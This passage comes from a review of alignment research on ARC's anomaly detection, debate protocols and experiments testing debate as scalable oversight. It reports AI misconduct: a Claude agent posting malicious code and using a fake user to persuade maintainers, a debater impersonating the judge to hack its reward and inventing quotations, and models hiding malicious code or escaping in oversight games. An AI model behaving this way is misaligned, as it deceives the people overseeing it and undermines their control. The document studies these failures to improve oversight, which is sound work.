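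Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But if the explanation can also include "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact, it will miss a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi knew of no way to determine which facts could be left unexplained.

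Another problem was the compute needed to search for the best explanation. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity connects the two. The search could then use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never find the model's deception.

One ARC researcher had hoped to postpone the question of brute facts but agreed after the exchange that any realistic application would have to address it. According to a bolder 2026 reply, evidently from Christiano, ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and accepts brute facts only about outside data. Among those, it prefers simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to express, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model. ARC also no longer has a budget to divide among facts. One explanation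 covers all the structure the model has learned, and the estimator handles unstructured details by running for longer.

This reply gives ARC a clearer target but, as its author admitted, also makes the plan more ambitious. It does not resolve Matolcsi's doubt that anyone can find such explanations, and ARC has not yet found one for even a tiny trained network.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi gave an example of a false alarm. A thief attacks with nanobots, which never appeared in training, and the AI honestly fights them off with nanobots of its own. The diamond is safe, but for an unusual reason, so the detector raises an alarm. The detector might also miss a betrayal by a model that had always acted to gain power, because the model would be acting for its usual reason.

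ARC had proposed testing what happens when parts of a plan are removed. Half of a plan to fake the video might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal, whereas half of an honest plan to defend the diamond might lose it, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi replied that the cameras would also disagree if the thief was tampering with them and the AI defended only half of them. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

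Matolcsi wrote in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that either the research direction was unsound or he had failed to grasp its basics after more than a year. ARC's methods have changed considerably since he left, so his posts are better evidence about how hard the goal is than about the current techniques.

### Which of the 2018 problems remain

In 2018, Christiano hoped to prevent catastrophes through adversarial training, verification and transparency. ARC's plan combines all three but uses estimates instead of proofs. ARC has dropped the idea of doing this by having people break questions into pieces.

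| Problem in 2018 | Its place in ARC's current work |
|---|---|
| Finding rare catastrophic behavior | The main target |
| Giving the overseer the model's knowledge | A target, since whatever the model learns in training should also enter the explanation |
| Keeping the cost competitive | Part of the stronger matching sampling principle |
| Detecting hidden side effects | Partly on hold, along with anomaly detection |
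| Defining a catastrophe | Little recent work |
| Splitting hard thinking into small tasks | Set aside |
| Keeping a large team of helpers trustworthy | Set aside, but it may return in the catastrophe detector |

The last problem may return because something has to decide which outputs are catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* suggests having a team of AI models investigate each output at length. Matolcsi asked how anyone would know whether such a team was still trustworthy when it consisted of copies of a model debating one another in an "infinite bureaucracy". Yudkowsky had asked much the same about amplification.

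His composition argument also has a counterpart inside the network. Winer pointed out that no single neuron can be deceptive, but deception can arise from their interactions. An estimator therefore has to break the model into pieces that are harmless individually and can't combine to produce deception. ARC's approach is to build estimates from terms that, as far as anyone can tell, are uncorrelated with one another.

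### Christiano's position in 2026

Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director. He also works one day a week at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

He regards ARC's work as a backup plan. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimated a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He thought it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but saw less than a 50% chance that explaining a network's behavior is not much harder than training the network to produce it. If the plan is going to fail, he saw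 a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He also wrote that he had underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work.

In November 2026, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that he began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that he and Hinton called training on human ratings, which Christiano had helped to invent, a temporary fix because it rewards high scores rather than real helpfulness. His example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation, then used a fake second user to persuade the software's maintainers to accept it.

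He had explained the longer-term danger in *Returning to ARC*. Developers can penalize the bad behavior they find, but a model that seeks reward may just try harder to avoid the penalty. A powerful enough model could do so by preventing people from noticing the problem or regaining control. In the comments, Christiano said that most other approaches depend on some change to training that gives models better motives. He thought ARC's methods, if they worked at all, would probably work even if every competitive form of training produced models that seek reward.

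## Debate protocols designed against obfuscated arguments

While Christiano turned to other methods, Irving and a small group of theorists kept looking for rules under which debate would work. Barnes and Christiano had concluded in 2020 that people can trust only arguments that are small enough to check in full or robust enough to hold up despite a few errors. Three protocols published since 2023 clarify which arguments can be judged through debate and what judging them requires.

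### Doubly-efficient debate

The original PSPACE theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for the honest debater. The honest debater should need little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge should need far less.

These protocols treat human judgment as an oracle, which answers a question in one step with no explanation. The debaters only predict what a person would say, which takes up nobody's time. Because the judge has to ask a real person, the rules should limit how many questions the judge asks.

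Suppose a researcher asks an AI whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to collect the studies, discard any with clear flaws, keep randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyze what is left. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice follows the instructions and writes down everything she does, including her predictions of human judgments.
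2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. A person checks only that step. Alice wins if it is correct.

For a task that takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the task is. For tasks of this kind, the result proves the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

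People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so another version has Alice state a probability. If she says 3/4 and Bob objects, raters vote, and she wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 3/4. Small errors could still add up over a long job, so the theorem requires that if every judgment's probability shifts by at most δ, the final answer's probability shifts by at most Kδ. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the savings disappear once K approaches √T. Even when K is 1, the protocol as written samples the disputed judgment millions of times, although theorists seldom try to make such numbers practical in a first proof.

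The main limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible even for an AI that solves the problem quickly. People could in principle follow a translation of anything a computer does, but if the AI relies on a shortcut it learned in training, the translation might be as long as the training data. The protocol therefore covers only arguments that Barnes and Christiano already counted as small enough to check. Its advantage is that the judge is a person checking one step, rather than a model trained to imitate a person reading every step.

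Splitting the argument recursively would avoid writing it all out, but it brings back obfuscated arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the sub-claims she asserts. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product's factors. Bob knows the factors and the copy doesn't, so he can expose her if she pretends to know them.

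The test fails if the copy can tell Bob's problem from the real one. For some problems, Bob can't prepare a test. Solving a proof-of-work puzzle, for instance, means finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a rare kind of output, and it is hard to invent such a puzzle together with its solution. The researchers could not define which problems were similar enough for a fair test, and moved on to a different protocol.

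### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, June 2025) introduced the prover-estimator debate protocol. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun later found an error in the main theorem, fixed it, and joined as co-authors of the paper's July 2026 revision (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026).

In earlier recursive debates, Bob had to find the false sub-claim in Alice's argument, which he can't do if the argument is obfuscated. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

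1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the question.
4. If the new probability differs from Bob's old one in the direction Alice bet on, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
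5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and the debate continues with it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the verdict settles Alice's final bet.

If Bob lies early on, he must eventually contradict himself or be judged by a human. An honest Alice then wins back more than she has lost, because the stakes rise each round.

Suppose a dishonest Alice offers ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick one, and it is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his estimate will typically be about one point off. She earns almost nothing because she doesn't know which sub-claim to bet against.

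Bob's probabilities can be inaccurate as long as Alice can't tell them from the truth. To prove that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an even guess and correct it whenever a test available to Alice distinguishes it from the true answers. After a limited number of corrections, no such test remains. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody can carry out this procedure, and the proof does not show that training would find this Bob. The bound on his size also contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. For ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion.

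### Stable decompositions

The protocol can also fail an honest Alice. Suppose her answer is correct but depends on 100 sub-claims that must all be true. Bob falsely claims that exactly one of them is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He therefore gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true, and her answer no chance of being correct. Whichever sub-claim she picks, she can only show that his estimate is one percentage point too low.

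Alice therefore needs a stable decomposition, in which small errors about the sub-claims have little effect on the conclusion. If each sub-claim's verdict has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, a decomposition is ρ-stable when

P(the conclusion flips) ≤ ρε

for every ε, however the errors depend on one another. In the example with 100 necessary sub-claims, ρ is 100. When a conclusion rests on many studies and a few bad ones would not overturn it, ρ can be as low as 4. The error in the 2025 version came from defining stability with conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one sub-claim given others. The corrected definition uses each sub-claim's overall probability.

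A reader suggested illustrating instability with the question of whether the largest person alive is a man. The answer is almost certainly yes if a random man is slightly more likely than not to be larger than a random woman, and almost certainly no if he is slightly less likely, so a tiny error in that probability reverses the conclusion.

If Alice is honest and has a stable decomposition whose sub-claims she can answer correctly, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ after d levels of splitting. A less honest Alice can expect at most that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. For example, with ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/256, and one who is right 90% of the time can expect at most about 0.9/256. Developers could therefore tell from her average payoff whether training had worked. If she has only unstable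 arguments, she loses even when she is right, which makes the method less useful but does not reward lying.

The protocol limits a dishonest Alice's payoff only on average over many questions, so she may still get away with a false answer to a particular one. The guarantee also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. For every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can limit her payoff, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. A dominant strategy would give a stronger guarantee, because it is a player's best choice whatever the other does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her.

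### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the 2025 paper's technical work but commented that the paper should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. Barnes also found the title a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it, but the 2026 revision kept it.

A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that looks obfuscated, so Barnes had always seen the problem as how to accept the honest ones among them. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 report.

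Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, it might rarely arise in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because an honest debater can usually find a short, stable argument. Barnes thought the honest side in the OpenAI debates might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, but cited translation as a likely exception. Second, someone might design rules for recognizing when the debaters would know which part of an argument was flawed.

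The authors largely agreed. They had already acknowledged in their announcement that they had not shown whether most questions have stable arguments. One reply to Barnes suggested that the paper should still change the minds of people who had not realized that only true arguments were at risk. Another agreed that experiments should come next and said that most earlier ones had been too weak to detect the problem.

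The discussion also covered whether Alice could make any argument stable by adding redundancy. Mathematicians can rewrite a calculation so that a single error shows up in many places, which produces plenty of evidence to check. But Alice would then have to know the answers to the rewritten sub-claims. The theorem requires this because the trick would otherwise make stability meaningless.

Barnes's objection is sound, because the protocol rejects the fragile arguments that caused problems in 2020, whether or not they are correct. But it still accepts stable arguments without making anyone write them out in full, and it does not require Bob to find a flaw that Alice can't find either.

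### Showing that an argument is too sensitive

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced Bob's probabilities with a calculation. The team included Chen and Brown-Cohen. Their rules are simpler:

1. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, must turn these answers into her answer to the whole claim.
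2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with it.
4. At the bottom level, a person judges the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

For example, Alice has written a research paper that relies on a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the true share is no more than half, she must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two thirds, so his chance of finding a false claim is at least

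(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Now suppose she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption. A single mistake would reduce the number to 49 and reverse the result, but Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can instead show that the result depends on a single paper, and Alice loses without anyone checking whether she was right.

The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight tᵢ of zero or more and makes the total weight as small as possible, subject to one condition:

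Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every set of sub-claims whose reversal would flip the result

The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight, and Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's overall answer is false, correcting all her false sub-answers would flip the result. Those sub-answers must therefore have a combined weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. In the majority example, the sensitivity is 4 when two thirds of the papers support the claim and 50 when only 50 of 99 do. When Alice's answers are correct, the sensitivity equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate, so both protocols need the same stable decompositions.

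The savings in human judgments multiply with each level of the tree. If Alice splits each claim into 99 sub-claims over three levels, the tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. With a sensitivity of 4, one debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 293 times raises that to 99%, and a human judges only one leaf in each debate. If every sub-claim had to be true, the sensitivity would be 99 and debate would save no human judgments.

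The table compares the three protocols on this example.

| Protocol | Arguments it can judge | Work required | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Any that Alice can write out in full | Alice writes out all 970,299 leaves, and a person checks one | Holds for every question, and honesty is a dominant strategy |
| Prover-estimator debate | Stable ones | On the order of 64 debates for a useful training signal, with an impractically large bound on Bob's size | Holds on average, if Bob can adapt to Alice |
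| October 2026 protocol | Stable ones | At most 64 debates on average to catch a false answer | Holds for every question, and honesty is a dominant strategy |

### A limit for black-box judgment

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better as long as human judgment remains a black box. Suppose every split in a tree of depth d has sensitivity at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different. A checker that gives the wrong verdict with probability at most ε must then ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ of those questions. In the example, a checker that is right 99% of the time must ask at least 63 of them.

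The proof's assumptions favor the checker, including that Bob is honest and that the checker can see the whole tree. Whatever questions the checker tends to ask, some set of bottom-level answers would reverse the conclusion if they all changed, and the checker is unlikely to ask about any of them. Unless it asks about at least one, it can't tell whether the conclusion is true.

The count includes Bob's predictions of human judgments as well as the judge's questions to real people. The result is therefore compatible with doubly-efficient debate, in which a person answers once but Bob has to check everything himself.

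This turns much of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 finding into a theorem. The work needed to check an argument is ρᵈ, which is low if the argument is small or if its conclusion would hold despite many errors. A 1,000-step argument that fails only if 100 steps are wrong has a sensitivity of 10. If a single error would make it fail, its sensitivity is 1,000.

The theorem does not support their other belief, that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. It also assumes that each human judgment reveals nothing about the others, but real judgments are related, and an expert may have a hunch about which half of an argument is wrong.

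In the October protocol, Bob does a calculation and makes a random choice, neither of which requires knowledge of the subject or even hunches about it. A simple program could therefore take his place, much as a coin flip could in the 2020 analysis.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) removed the second debater in *How to Avoid Debate*, objecting that debate requires two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. In their protocols, a single model proves to a judge that it carried out a computation correctly. One set of protocols works when errors in a small share of the human judgments would not change the result. Developers might achieve this by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. The whole computation must be specified at the start, whereas Alice can split claims as she goes.

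Li and colleagues suggested two ways around their limit. The rules might exploit the fact that a lying Alice's computation is also limited, which their proof doesn't take into account. Or researchers might stop treating human judgment as a black box. In classical complexity theory, a judge can verify any PSPACE computation with one untrusted prover, but the proof of this result uses the program's code. Li and colleagues thought it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgment, but left open the possibility that a weaker assumption about how people judge would help.

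The other protocol by Chen and colleagues makes such an assumption. If the black box is a low-degree polynomial, a formula whose values at different points constrain one another, the judge needs to consult it only once. The guarantee holds against cheating models with limited computation. A database can be put into this form, so the method could check an AI's use of a large body of facts. Human judgment is not known to have any such structure, and Chen and colleagues presented the result as a first step toward handling black boxes that a simple machine learning model could learn.

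### Whether debaters can learn to play

The dominant-strategy result shows how debaters should play if they can already predict the judge's decision. That November, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argued in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that this omits the central problem, because debate is a training method and the debaters have to learn from verdicts. They also thought an AI's advantage over people was more likely to come from facts it had learned than from solving extremely hard computational problems.

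In the model, questions arrive one at a time. A proposer answers each question, a responder argues against the answer, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters know which judges are possible but not which one they have, and they never see the correct answers. Performance is measured by how many wrong answers the proposer gives.

One example shows how training could go wrong. The same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer has two possible arguments. One always leads the judge to the correct answer, while the other makes the verdict depend entirely on what the responder says. There is a 1 in 4 chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the responder agrees, the judge approves, and the proposer has no reason to change.

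The usual objective allows this lazy behavior because it penalizes the responder for every lost debate, and in the worst case the responder loses them all whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues proposed counting only the debates the responder could have won. A responder trained this way always objects, and the proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

Even with the better objective, debaters can learn less well by competing than by cooperating. In another constructed example, opposing debaters may get half of all questions wrong, while debaters who cooperate to work out what the judge accepts make at most one mistake. But cooperation requires both debaters to want the correct answer, and debate makes them compete so that developers don't have to rely on that. The example therefore doesn't show that developers could safely do without competition.

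Mistakes by the judge are a more direct concern. If the best cooperating debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can in some cases cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes in the long run. If d is 10 and 1% of verdicts are wrong, the debaters could be wrong on 10% of questions, to within a constant factor.

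A consistent bias might be worse than those wrong verdicts, which could fall anywhere. A reader of the 2025 announcement asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable, since Alice chooses the sub-claims and could exploit this. The reply was that if people are biased, the full tree of human judgments may give the wrong answer, and even a protocol that evaluates the tree perfectly would reproduce the error.

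## Tests of debate with human and AI judges

Debate can work only as well as its judges do, regardless of what has been proved about it in theory. Since 2022, researchers have measured whether hearing two sides makes a judge more accurate, at first with people arguing about stories and later with AI models as debaters, judges or both. The newest experiments also train models on the judge's verdicts, as proposed in 2018.

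### Stories the judge could not read

Many early tests used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate the answers in one or two turns for human judges who did not have full access to the passage. The debates did not make the judges more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several mixed results.

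Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023. Their judges could see only the lines of the passage that debaters quoted, and were more accurate after hearing two people argue than after hearing one. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found a benefit with AI debaters for both human judges and weaker AI judges, and it grew when they made the debaters more persuasive.

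In the hidden-text experiments, the debaters know more than the judge mainly because the researchers have withheld the text, and a debater can close that gap by quoting the right sentence. But someone overseeing a much more capable AI might have the whole proof or program and still not understand it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of that advantage came from finding evidence.

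*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge was a weaker model than the debaters but saw the same material. On these tasks, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

### Consultancy and the choice of comparison

The usual alternative to debate in these studies is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Researchers normally assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that judges do worse in consultancy than in debate, and that many errors in Michael's study arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

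Whether the consultant is assigned an answer or chooses its own has a large effect on the judge's accuracy. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher in the field explained that an earlier study's AI judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. On a question with two possible answers, such a judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant argues for the correct answer and 10% of the time when it argues for the wrong one, which averages to 50% if each is assigned equally often. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is correct 90% of the time, the same judge is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

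Researchers call the second arrangement open consultancy. It tests how much a judge gains from a model that is mostly trying to be right, while assigned consultancy tests what happens if the model is trying to mislead. Debate may well outperform only one of them. Even if it outperforms both, the judge may do worse than with no advice, so some studies also test a judge working alone.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael addressed the problem of the gullible judge by training one whose confidence matched how often it was right. They then trained a language model to win debates about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters got stronger, but no version of consultancy had this effect.

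### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

Two recent studies tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI models, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Consultancy tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right.

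Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic airliners or only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that no supersonic airliner ever flew will probably choose the second answer, which is wrong. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief like this. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued in three turns of up to 100 words each.

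Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Because the debate group began well below 50%, random guessing after the debate would have raised its accuracy by 8.7 points, so the arguments need to explain only the remaining 7.6 points of the gain. Combining several judges' verdicts, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the case with each other after the debate did not improve accuracy.

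People may also need a minimum level of knowledge before debate can help them, as Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2024 project by Rein in which models debated code in front of people who had never programmed. The results were mostly negative.

### AI judges

Training a model takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so AI judges would have to give most of them. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to eight AI models, and the results varied widely. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before it read the arguments to 90.4% after. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models were already right at least 84% of the time before reading the arguments, so they were not much like a judge who can't assess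 the work.

The researchers also told some models to hold a mistaken belief. In this condition, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to compare with the human ones because a belief written into a prompt is also an instruction, so a model that keeps it may just be following the prompt.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. In their version, a proposer writes a solution and defends it, and a critic states whether it agrees. Neither has to argue for something it considers false. A weaker model then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy by the same proposer on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. Their score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge gains little by approving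 everything. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judges who checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
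| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and many judges stopped checking the criticism and summarized it instead. Because the two conditions always occurred together, these five pairs can't show which one matters more.

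Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. This matters for training because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to produce more like it. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not provide the same benefit, so the extra computation did not explain the improvement. The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. Judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw any rebuttals. The study is therefore better evidence for having a second model check the work than for the game proposed in 2018, in which the critic is rewarded for winning.

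### Falling behind the debaters

How well judges do also depends on how far behind the debaters they are. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and an opponent, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

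1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A model's general ability does not always make it a stronger opponent in a particular game. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, generally stronger models were better judges but had hardly any advantage as debaters, as one would expect if two strong debaters cancel each other out. But when models hid malicious behavior in code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

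Engels and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how often oversight in several steps succeeds across a gap of 400 points. The rate was less than 52% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI. All four rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

Debate does best in this comparison, but its advantage depends on the two debaters opposing each other. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, but did not test this. On one of the four sets of debate questions, stronger models were not much better judges than weaker ones.

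### Training models by debate

In most of these experiments, the debaters were people or models that had already been trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used the judge's verdicts to train a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

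In the comparison condition, the model played only Alice, who writes a solution and receives a reward if the judge accepts it. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticizes the solution and receives the rest of the reward. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge (reward hacking). Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

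Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate (74.7%) than without it (72.6%), which closed about 45% of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers (77.3%). For supervising work that nobody can check, the stability is more important than the higher peak, because developers would not know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

The result depended on restricting Bob. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote increasingly long criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors. The researchers concluded that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules stop them. They also told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward outweighed this instruction, and he rarely conceded late in training. With a weaker judge,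 he often invented quotations from Alice's work. Letting Alice reply made that judge more reliable, which suggests that rebuttals can matter in training even though they didn't affect the verdicts Elasky and colleagues studied.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training, which takes fewer resources than actually training a model. It generated 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in coding, logic and formal mathematics, along with 50 criticisms of each solution, and then favored the solutions that did best with the judge. Without a critic, this lowered accuracy on the coding problems. Adding a critic prevented the drop, but also favoring the most effective criticisms made almost no further difference.

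That appears to conflict with the Google DeepMind experiments, in which critics that did not learn alongside Alice were no better than having no critic. The methods may explain the difference, because Arcadia selected among existing answers one problem at a time and so could not discover a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. A critic may not need to learn until the proposer has found such tricks. Neither study settles the disagreement, which is important because the original argument for debate relies on an opponent who keeps improving.

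Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, but the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% and the prover hardly changed. They blamed a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training. But the failure is weak evidence about what a more capable prover would learn, because they used small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and in the transcript they published, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

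### Whether models produce obfuscated arguments

People made the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. The model debates described here have produced no clear case, but they gave such arguments little chance to appear. Guan and Hou acknowledged that they did not measure obfuscation, and Elasky and colleagues thought the problem did not directly apply to their format. Most of the debates were a few short speeches with no branching sub-claims. Anthropic (2023) also chose a single transcript without a tree for its debate experiments, accepting that some questions might then take enormous resources to resolve or be impossible to resolve.

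The tricks that models did learn were easier to expose than obfuscated arguments. When Bob invented a quotation from Alice, she knew what she had written and could point out the lie. The honest side has nothing so specific to point to in an obfuscated argument.

One side experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer. They trained Bob on correct answers, either to decide whether a solution was right or to convince the judge of the truth. He learned to do the first accurately but improved very slowly at the second. As in the physics debates, then, Bob could recognize a wrong solution more easily than he could persuade the judge that it was wrong. The researchers suspected that the judge was stubborn or unreliable. They did not report whether Bob could identify the faulty step.

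A direct test would have to measure that. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose questions with known answers, and one model argues for a wrong answer through several levels of sub-claims. Honest arguments of the same length serve as a comparison.
2. A second model states whether the conclusion is true.
3. The second model names the step that fails, and researchers compare its choice with a random guess.
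4. A proof checker or a much stronger model identifies the step that actually fails.

Suppose the arguments have 64 steps and one error each. If the second model rejects 95% of the false conclusions but finds the error only 2% of the time, it is no better than chance at locating errors, and the arguments are obfuscated. If it finds the error 60% of the time, the errors are ordinary mistakes. Researchers could plant errors to see whether critics can find them. To learn whether debate training produces obfuscated arguments, they would need to repeat the test throughout a dishonest debater's training. Guan and Hou proposed a similar benchmark, with deep trees, hidden flaws and claims that are much harder to check than to make, but thought that stable training had to come first.

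### Debate in safety plans

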